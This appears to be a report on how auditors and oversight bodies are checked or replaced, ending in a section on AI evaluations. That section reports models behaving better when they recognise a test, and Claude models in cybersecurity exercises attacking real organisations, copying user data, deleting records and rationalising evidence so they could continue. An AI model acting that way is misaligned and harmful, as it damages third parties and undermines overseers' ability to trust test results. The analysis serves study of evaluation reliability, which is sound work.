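| 20 July 2026 | Boeing's delegates | Boeing's delegates |

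FAA (2025) based the first step on a "thorough review" of production quality. FAA (2026) based the second on eight months in which both sides had made comparable findings. Neither announcement gives the findings or a figure that Boeing had to reach, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the test was.

Having Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks was still a sensible design. Both checked aircraft from the same production lines, so if Boeing's delegates had been much more lenient, they would have reported fewer problems than the FAA. It also let Boeing show that its checks were reliable while the FAA still checked many of the aircraft.

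But the comparison has limits. Boeing's delegates knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and may have been stricter than usual. The two sides could also have agreed because they missed the same faults. Both might overlook missing bolts behind a panel, for example. And the trial was too short to test for rare faults. Suppose each side checked 150 aircraft, and one in 500 had a fault as serious as the missing bolts. Boeing's delegates would have had a 74 per cent chance of never encountering such a fault.

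The FAA could cover some of these gaps by re-inspecting a few of the aircraft Boeing has passed, chosen at random and without warning. It has instead promised to keep auditing the factories and to move inspectors from the final check to earlier stages of assembly. This fits the lesson of the door plug, provided the inspectors plan their audits better than before. Boeing is also building faster. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the FAA has raised its monthly limit on 737 MAX production from 38 to 47.

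### Industrial silicone in breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

PIP held a valid certificate throughout the fraud. European law required makers of such implants to hire a notified body, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, to audit its quality system. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the industrial silicone before they arrived.

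An early warning came in 2000, when American inspectors visited PIP and found serious faults in how it made its saltwater-filled implants. French surgeons later noticed that its silicone implants were rupturing unusually often. The French regulator, not the notified body, inspected the factory in March 2010 and exposed the fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017), she argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. For example, a factory that makes 1,000 implants with 300 grams of silicone in each needs 300 kilograms of the approved material. An auditor who finds invoices for only 50 kilograms knows that most of the implants contain something else.

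But TÜV Rheinland did not have to look. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) sets out the duties of a notified body under the law of the time:

| Had to | Had no general duty to |
|---|---|
| Check that the maker kept to its approved quality system | Make unannounced inspections |
| Take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might break the rules | Examine the devices |
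| Decide, where appropriate, whether the certificate could stand | Examine the maker's business records |

Auditors had to investigate only after seeing evidence of a problem, and they had no general duty to look in the places where that evidence was. This was a weakness because auditors who checked less were less likely to see anything that would require them to investigate further.

### Who pays when the auditor was deceived?

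PIP became insolvent, so its victims turned to the auditor. The Court of Justice held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages from them. National courts disagreed:

| Year | Court | Result for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Commercial court in Toulon, France | Liable, whether or not PIP had deceived it |
| 2015 | French appeal court | Not liable |
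| 2017 | Germany's Federal Court of Justice | Not liable to Schmitt |
| 2018 | France's highest court | 2015 ruling quashed, new hearing ordered |
| 2021 | Paris appeal court | Negligent |

National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that every German court that ruled on the implants before the European judgment sided with TÜV Rheinland.

The threat of a court judgment 16 years later gave an auditor in 2005 little incentive to read a client's invoices, especially since nobody could predict how the courts would rule. A clear legal duty to check purchases would have given PIP's victims a stronger case and the auditor more reason to read the invoices.

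### Surprise visits and joint assessments

The scandal heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device law, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years and test samples of their products. The EU's 2017 regulation made unannounced visits compulsory, but only once every five years.

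Unannounced visits matter most when an auditee can hide the evidence in a few days, as PIP did. Their frequency matters too, because if they come every five years, a new fraud will run for an average of two and a half years before the first visit, even if that visit is certain to expose it. Testing product samples adds a check that does not depend on how the factory looks during a visit. If half of a company's implants contain the wrong silicone, testing five at random has a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one.

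The EU also changed the way governments check notified bodies. Each member state had designated and supervised its own, yet their certificates were valid throughout the EU. A manufacturer could choose a notified body in any member state, as PIP chose a German one, so a single lax authority could put patients everywhere at risk. Joint assessments, compulsory since 2013, bring in outsiders. Under the 2017 regulation they work as follows:

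1. A firm that wants to become a notified body applies to its national authority, which reviews the application.
2. The Commission appoints a team, normally of three experts. One represents the Commission and the other two come from other member states.
3. The national authority and the team visit the firm together and examine its procedures, staff and files.
4. The firm plans how to correct any faults, and the team gives its opinion before the authority decides.

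The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017, as some lost their designation and others gave it up. This suggests that the new assessments were harder to pass, but it isn't evidence that the remaining bodies catch more faults, because small competent firms may also have left to avoid the cost. The decline also contributed to the shortage that now makes large notified bodies hard to remove.

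### Auditors inside and outside the company

Boeing's delegates worked inside the company they were checking, and they learned of the danger but did not report it. TÜV Rheinland was outside PIP, but it saw mainly what PIP chose to show it and never learned of the fraud. TÜV Rheinland was not fully independent either, because PIP had chosen it and paid its fees.

The two cases therefore needed different remedies. Delegates need a safe way to report directly to the regulator, and some assurance that speaking up will not end their careers. Boeing employees, including delegates, told an FAA expert panel that they questioned whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Better protection from retaliation would not have shown TÜV Rheinland's auditors the hidden silicone. Outside auditors need both the right and the duty to arrive unannounced, open the product and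 read the invoices.

Should a public body do the checking instead? Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine American systems for auditing high-risk industries. They divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and ask who does each part:

| Industry | Who audits |
|---|---|
| Aircraft safety | Public bodies are heavily involved in all three parts |
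| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | Public bodies and the plant's own staff collect evidence, and public bodies judge it |
| Security of radio devices | Private auditors collect and judge evidence, and public bodies check the auditors |
| Company accounts | Private auditors do most of the work |

Public bodies did more of the checking where a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, compliance was expensive to verify and the evidence was sensitive. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. Private auditors did more where there were too many products or companies for a public body to check. On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most critical tests of advanced AI models, such as those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle governance and security audits under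 public oversight. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison describes who audits, not how well. The 737 MAX also shows that such a description can mislead, because Boeing's employees did most of the certification work even though aviation ranks among the most public of the nine systems. Besides knowing that a public body is in charge, we need to know how much of the evidence its own staff examine.

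### Which lessons carry over to other industries?

Boeing builds a few dozen 737s a month, so the FAA could inspect every one for nearly six years. Nobody could do the same for hundreds of thousands of implants, especially as opening an implant destroys it. But random samples are good at catching a company that cheats all the time, and PIP's fraud affected so many implants that a handful of tests would have exposed it. A small sample would almost certainly miss a set of bolts missing from one aircraft, so rare lapses like that require checks on every unit or on the production process.

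Harm also came to light faster with the MAX than with the implants. Two crashes within five months led regulators around the world to ground the plane. Ruptured implants appeared one at a time, over years, in different surgeons' clinics, so no single surgeon could see the pattern. An industry needs a central record of failures when they emerge slowly and in many places.

Joint assessments solve a problem that arises when many authorities approve auditors for one market. The United States has a single aviation regulator, so the nearest equivalent in aviation is the international audit of national regulators. Joint assessments would suit an industry whose auditors can be approved in one state and then work in all of them.

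The FAA could also take over from Boeing's delegates because it employed inspectors who could do the same work. European regulators did not certify implants themselves, so they could not take over from a notified body. An overseer that wants to withdraw an auditor's approval quickly should keep enough skilled staff to do some of the auditing itself.

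## How are oversight bodies themselves examined or replaced?

An oversight body is harder to replace than an auditor because the law usually gives it a monopoly. When Mozilla stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, certificate authorities could hire another auditor, but an aircraft maker that distrusts the FAA has no other American agency to turn to. Whoever removes such a body has to build a successor while someone keeps doing the daily work.

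It is also hard to find anyone qualified to judge an oversight body. Most of a country's experts on reactor safety work for its nuclear regulator or for the companies the regulator supervises. The ministers who oversee the regulator can change it but lack the expertise to judge it. They also may not want it to be strict, because a strict regulator delays projects now, while the harm from a lax one may come only after they have left office.

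### Accreditation bodies examine one another

One solution to the shortage of experts is to have staff from other countries' accreditation bodies evaluate UKAS and its counterparts. According to IAAC's *Peer evaluator*, a page from the Inter-American group of accreditation bodies, these evaluators read documents, watch the body's assessors at work on site and study how it reached its decisions. They check whether the body meets ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. IAAC's *International recognition* explains that independent peers also evaluate the regional groups that organise these visits.

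Two international organisations used to run the system, ILAC for laboratories and inspection bodies and the IAF mainly for certifiers. On 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, took over both roles, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. ILAC promised that the regional groups and peer evaluation would continue as before. The merger changes little for a laboratory, because ILAC and the IAF were never rivals. But the new organisation is the highest authority in its field, so there is no higher body to notice if all its members are too lax.

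Peer evaluation resembles Hurwicz's circle of guards and has the same weakness, because an evaluator who writes a harsh report about a foreign colleague may be evaluated by that colleague's staff a few years later. A scandal that makes customers doubt accredited certificates would also hurt all the bodies, which gives them a reason to be strict in private and say little in public. To guard against leniency, evaluators could have a second team redo a few of the body's decisions without seeing the originals.

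### The UN audits aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation regulators. Its auditors check whether a country has aviation laws, enough trained inspectors, and procedures for licensing and monitoring airlines and for dealing with safety hazards. The country's score is the share of audit questions on which it is rated satisfactory.

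By January 2025, ICAO had examined regulators in 187 countries, which together oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic. ICAO's *Safety Monitoring* reports an average score of 66.3 per cent in 2018, so regulators fell short on about a third of the questions on average. Anyone can look up and compare countries' latest scores in ICAO's *USOAP Results*.

In 1997, countries agreed to let the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audit their aviation regulators. ICAO later visited on a six-year cycle, which was expensive and gave every country the same attention regardless of how good its regulator was (Donoghue, 2010, *A New Approach*). It therefore switched to continuous monitoring, which uses data about each country to help decide where to send auditors.

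The audits are good at finding a regulator with no inspectors or no legal power to ground an airline, but are less likely to expose one that has both and defers to a manufacturer. The FAA had laws, engineers and written procedures when it certified the 737 MAX, but it did not fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS.

The FAA assesses whether foreign aviation regulators meet ICAO's minimum standards. Neither body can dismiss a regulator that fails, but the FAA can restrict the service that the country's airlines offer to the United States. In May 2021 it moved Mexico down to Category 2, the failing grade. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add routes, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names. This gave the airlines a good reason to press their government for a better regulator.

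FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) describes more than two years of joint work, including several visits by American experts, before Mexico regained the top safety rating that September. A representative of NBAA, the American business aviation association, recalled that the FAA had downgraded Mexico before, around 2010, and restored its rating after about four months. Either those quick fixes did not last or new faults developed later. A follow-up audit a few years after each restoration would help catch any new decline.

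### New York State tests a city agency

An examiner can test an oversight body by redoing some of its work, even without matching its expertise. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences in how it treats people by sex and race, and must publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

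In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official whom the city's mayor cannot dismiss, called that enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes two tests behind the verdict:

- The Comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software. Operators misrouted 75 per cent of the calls, which never reached the department.
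- The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible breaches.

If all 17 are real breaches and include the one the department found, the department missed 94 per cent of them. The true figure could be lower, because no court had confirmed these potential breaches. But the gap is too wide for a few borderline cases to explain. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

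The department had received very few complaints, and according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), it had not checked whether complaints were getting through. The test calls show why it should have, since an agency that waits for complaints can wrongly conclude that companies are obeying the law when its phone line is broken.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and the mayor plans to add 71 posts to its staff of 450, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). Its largest recent settlement, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay, so it doesn't show that the department has become better at spotting defective bias audits. The Comptroller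 could test this by repeating the calls and reviewing a new sample of companies.

### How KPMG learned what the PCAOB would inspect

An oversight body can also be compromised when its staff take jobs at the firms they inspect. In 2013, PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined. To improve its results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had helped to inspect it. The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019) records that he arrived in May 2015 with the confidential list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, and that a senior partner told him to remember who paid him.

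Two more PCAOB employees then helped. The SEC found that Cynthia Holder sent Sweet confidential documents while she was seeking a job at KPMG. She joined the firm that August. Jeffrey Wada stayed at the PCAOB and became angry when it passed him over for promotion. In March 2016 he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the board would inspect.

KPMG had already signed its reports on those clients, but it had 45 days to assemble the final files. Its staff used the time to review and revise the files for seven banks. Inspectors later did not criticize how KPMG had audited the banks' general reserves for bad loans, previously a weak point, and they cited two of the seven audits as unusually good work.

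After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements. In six of them, KPMG had not audited loan reserves properly. If each of the seven audits KPMG had been warned about had the same 60 per cent chance of a deficiency, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 600. The comparison is imperfect because the seven banks were in a special KPMG programme that may have improved their audits even without the leak.

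The PCAOB did not discover the leak itself. In February 2017 Wada passed on that year's list, and a KPMG partner became suspicious when she received a warning about her own audit. Colleagues took the matter to KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. By then the firm had been receiving confidential information for nearly two years.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered widespread cheating by its auditors on internal training exams. A jury convicted Wada and a KPMG executive of wire fraud in 2019, but prosecutors later conceded that they had not shown the inspection plans to be "property", as the fraud law required. An appeals court sent the cases back for dismissal in December 2023, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*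 reports that Holder, Sweet and two others who had pleaded guilty also had their convictions thrown out.

A waiting period before inspectors can join a firm they have inspected would make such favours less valuable. It would not have stopped Wada, who acted after being denied a promotion. An overseer could give fewer people the full list of audits to be inspected, and choose some of those audits only after their files have closed. It could also put a different decoy client on each inspector's copy of the list, so that unusual activity around a decoy would reveal both the leak and its source.

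### Removing a college accreditor twice

In the United States, students can receive federal grants and loans only if an accreditor recognised by the Department of Education has approved their college. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) had held that recognition since 1956. The colleges it approved included those of Corinthian, a large for-profit company that collapsed in 2015 amid lawsuits over deceptive recruiting.

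An accreditor normally has to renew its recognition by the US Department of Education at least every five years. The department's career staff review the application and publish their findings. An advisory panel then holds a public hearing. The department, the House and the Senate each appoint six of the panel's 18 members. A senior department official decides whether to renew recognition, and the accreditor can appeal to the Secretary of Education and then to the courts.

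| Date | Who acted | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Staff and advisory panel | ACICS failed 21 criteria | Both recommended removal, the panel by 10 votes to 3 |
| December 2016 | Secretary John King | It failed at least five | Recognition withdrawn |
| March 2018 | Federal judge | The department had ignored relevant evidence | Case returned to the department |
| November 2018 | Secretary Betsy DeVos | It failed two | Recognition continued |
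| June 2021 | Senior official | It failed seven, in 12 instances | Recognition withdrawn again |
| August 2022 | Department, on appeal | | Withdrawal final |

The first removal failed because officials rushed it. In March 2016, political appointees had the staff send ACICS extra questions, and the department gave it until May to answer some of them. The head of the accreditation staff warned that nobody would have time to read the answers before the June hearing. The appointees went ahead anyway, and nobody read the answers. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *The Department’s Recognition of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* (2021) also reports that staff felt pressured and thought some questions were irrelevant. The head of the staff said they would have reached the same conclusions without the questions.

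The panel meets twice a year, so waiting for its next meeting would have taken about six months. Instead, ACICS regained its recognition in April 2018 and did not finally lose it until more than four years later.

The 2018 review did consider the missing evidence, but DeVos's department sent it to neither the career staff nor the panel. One senior official analysed it and found that ACICS met 19 of the 21 criteria it had previously been found to fail. Two lawyers helped edit her text. The law allowed this. The inspector general examined six of the official's conclusions and found that the evidence she cited supported them. But the department's guidelines did not say how much evidence was enough, so two reviewers could read the same file and disagree.

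In February 2020 *USA Today* reported that it could find no students or teachers at Reagan National University, which ACICS had accredited. The U.S. Department of Education opened an inquiry nine days later. The senior department official relied on that inquiry and three others in deciding to end the department's recognition of ACICS (U.S. Department of Education, 2021). The four inquiries found, among other faults, that ACICS lacked adequate staff and money and did not monitor colleges properly.

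ACICS oversaw 237 institutions with some 361,000 students in 2016, according to Higher Ed Dive, but only about 3,800 students remained in 2022. The first withdrawal, in 2016, had therefore greatly reduced the number of students who depended on ACICS, even though a judge later sent the decision back. It was hard on some colleges. About 18 months after the decision, 111 of roughly 270 campuses had found another accreditor, around 85 had not and 61 had closed, some for unrelated reasons, according to a count from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cited by Higher Ed Dive.

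### Two regulators that governments abolished

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the March 2011 tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, a commission appointed by parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator. The regulator and the operator had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off the plant's power.

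Japan abolished its nuclear safety agency in September 2012. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, sits under the environment ministry and has five commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. Most of its first staff came from the old agency, but it wrote tougher standards and required every reactor to pass a new review before restarting.

The US Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars from them and inspected their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. A month later a government inspector general reported that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts from companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job there. By October 2011 the Interior Department had divided the service into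 three separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

### Did anything change except the name?

In 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team of foreign regulators to review Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, which had replaced the country's previous nuclear regulator after the Fukushima accident. The team praised the authority's independence and openness but found its inspections too rigid and recommended changing the law behind them. Japan changed the law in 2017 and introduced a new inspection system in 2020. In 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, the first refusal under the safety standards adopted after Fukushima.

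The American results were worse. GAO reported in 2016 that the new offshore safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in investigating accidents and enforcing the rules, and that it relied on procedures from before the disaster. Separating safety from revenue had removed a conflict of interest but had not improved inspectors' methods.

Besides moving the regulator, Japan changed the standards and reopened old approvals, which may explain the difference, though two cases are too few to prove it. Public opinion also turned against nuclear power after Fukushima, so the old agency might have become stricter too. A stricter regulator is not necessarily more accurate, since refusing a safe reactor is a false alarm.

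The accident record cannot settle the matter yet. Japan's first commercial reactor started in 1966, so the country had one disaster of this kind in about 45 years. At that rate, the chance of any 14 years passing without another is 73 per cent. Most of Japan's reactors have also been shut for much of the time since 2012.

Ithaka S+R's *Overseeing the Overseers* notes that there is little systematic evidence on how federal oversight of accreditors affects colleges or their students.

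A government could test whether a new oversight body is better than the one it replaced by giving the new inspectors a sample of the old body's files, with the verdicts removed and some known failures included. If they pass the same failures, the new body is no better at catching them. Someone outside both bodies should choose the files, because a new regulator has a motive to make the old one look bad. Repeating the test after five years would show whether any improvement had lasted.

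### When the honest overseer is the target

The power to remove bad overseers can also be used to remove good ones. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who audit federal departments from within. The law required 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons for each dismissal, but the inspectors general received short emails that cited changing priorities. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, partly because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again.

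That April the president had also ordered the Secretary of Education to hold accreditors to account, if necessary by ending their recognition, for diversity standards that amounted to unlawful discrimination. The department used the same power to end recognition against ACICS. It can use this power to protect students from an accreditor that breaks the law or to punish one whose views the government dislikes. Outsiders can tell which it is doing only if the department publishes specific findings under criteria it also applies to other accreditors.

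ACICS probably deserved to lose its recognition as an accreditor in 2016, but the process was unfair because the US Department of Education left evidence unread. A department that does this could just as easily remove a sound accreditor.

### Protecting good overseers without keeping bad ones

Fixed terms of recognition force a review of an oversight body even when nobody wants to start one. This safeguard is limited in the United States, where rules automatically extend an accreditor's recognition if it expires before the Secretary of Education decides an appeal. PCAOB members serve staggered five-year terms, but these give them little protection from removal, because the SEC has been able to dismiss them at will since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010.

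Courts can overturn an arbitrary removal more easily when the rules state the grounds for removal. But detailed criteria don't guarantee consistent decisions. The rules for recognizing college accreditors listed more than 90 criteria, yet two administrations reached nearly opposite conclusions about the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS). New evidence explains part of the difference, and a lack of guidance on how much proof was needed may explain more of it. The inspector general recommended adding that guidance and a second layer of expert review.

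The advisory panel was more consistent than the politicians. Both the panel and the career staff recommended removing ACICS in 2016 and again in 2021, under different presidents. Dividing the panel's appointments among three institutions makes it hard for one party to pack it quickly. But the panel only advises, and in 2018 the Secretary legally bypassed it. Dividing the appointments would be a stronger safeguard if a Secretary had to publish reasons for overruling or bypassing the panel.

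All these safeguards take time, which matters when the overseer really is failing. Suppose an independent review takes a year, during which a failing body does 40 units of harm. Removing an honest body does 200, and the review prevents four in five such mistakes. If a share *h* of attempted removals are aimed at honest bodies, the review is worth the delay when

160*h* > 40(1 − *h*)

or when *h* is more than 20 per cent. Now suppose that the government can hand the body's most dangerous work to somebody else during the review. This cuts the harm from a failing body to 10, but also does 10 of harm if the body is honest. The review is then worthwhile if *h* is more than about 6 per cent.

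Temporarily limiting an overseer's powers makes it much easier to give the overseer a fair hearing. But a government that wants a weak regulator could impose the limits and never finish the review, so they should lapse on a fixed date unless an independent panel votes to extend them.

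## When should an AI evaluation stop being trusted?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks, used to compare models. Companies use evaluation results to decide whether a model is safe to release, but a test can become useless within months. Retiring a test is simpler than removing an auditor or an oversight body, because it doesn't take away anyone's livelihood or require a hearing. But no overseer approves most AI evaluations, so it is usually up to the people who built a test, or a company that uses it, to say that it no longer works.

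### Scores near the ceiling

The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, and the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no AI model had solved before. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

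On a test of 40 problems, a model that solves 97 per cent of such problems gets a perfect score 30 per cent of the time. A model that solves 99 per cent gets one 67 per cent of the time. The second model fails a third as often, but telling the two apart reliably would take about 770 problems.

Saturation does not make old scores wrong, so it justifies narrowing what a test is used for rather than withdrawing it entirely. Tier 4 can still show whether a small, cheap model has caught up with last year's best. But some companies use a low score as evidence that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Once the model passes the test, the company loses that evidence and needs another argument for safety.

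*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a harder test made up of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks proofs, so there is no answer key that could contain errors, although somebody could still mistranslate a conjecture into Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 per cent), and four other models solved none. The test leaves plenty of room for improvement, but it cannot rank those four models either.

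### Faulty questions

Four months before Tier 4 became saturated, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June. The errors affected 42 per cent of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose after the corrections, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, so the old version had been mostly reliable for comparing models, although it had understated how good they were.

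A test's owner has the same choices about old scores as an overseer has about a removed auditor's certificates. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that when Epoch AI found a misstated problem in an earlier version of its test, it gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10 per cent on Tier 4 and adjusted their scores. Epoch AI has also kept the old version online. This openness is especially valuable because OpenAI supports FrontierMath and its models are tested on it.

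Very hard tests tend to collect faulty questions because they are built from questions that models seem to fail. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, admitted only questions that leading models had failed. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer, and that models can answer 80 per cent of the sound ones. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to them is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 to about 21 per cent.

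FutureHouse, a research non-profit, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent on this version.

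### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass tests the model cannot see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to stop too (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

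One reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or solutions during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did this for one problem when given only its ID number. Each model had therefore seen some of the material, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much this raised their scores.

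The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently, and engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests rejected correct repairs for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so progress may have slowed because the test had little left to measure. The audit covered only problems that the model had often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accepted incorrect repairs.

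The flaws helped to expose the contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the option from the software's release notes. A test designer could include a few impossible problems on purpose, because a model that solves them has probably seen the answers.

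OpenAI was ranking its competitors' models, so it had an interest in whether the test stayed in use. But it published examples that others can check, and it found that its own models were contaminated too.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. Engineers judged 34.1 per cent of the tasks to be broken. For 9.4 per cent of all tasks, their most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient, which leaves roughly a quarter that were unfairly strict, unclear or misleading. A model that solved all the tasks except these would score about 75 per cent, so a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed some of them. It may have guessed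 what the hidden tests required or seen the solutions.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, or safety report, for GPT-6.2 Astra described more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. Anthropic also looks for such signs in its Claude models, and assessed "evaluation awareness" in Claude Opus 4.5.

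Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of tasks it takes to be real and 1 per cent of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it misbehaves in 2.8 per cent of all tests. If a new version recognises 95 per cent, that rate falls to about 1.5 per cent. The new version looks almost twice as safe, although both versions misbehave in 10 per cent of tasks they take to be real.

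A model may recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it would otherwise, so recognition alone is not enough reason to discard a test. Researchers can check for this by running the same task with stronger or weaker signs that it is artificial. If the model's behaviour changes, its test score is not a reliable guide to how it will behave in real use.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test.

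### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The exercises came from Irregular, an outside company, and each required the model to break into a fictional target's machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

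The search had missed some runs with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a leaked password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database. |
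| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. |
| An unreleased research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its exercise impossible, then attacked an unrelated machine. |

The tests were badly designed. None of the instructions stated which systems the model was allowed to attack. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times after breaking its target, but the test gave it no way to do so, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. An impossible problem is a useful trap in a programming test, but in a hacking test it can lead a model to look for other targets.

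The models also behaved badly, so better tests would not have solved everything. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. In September it admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote. It had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs of a real network made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece were much more likely to judge the network real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

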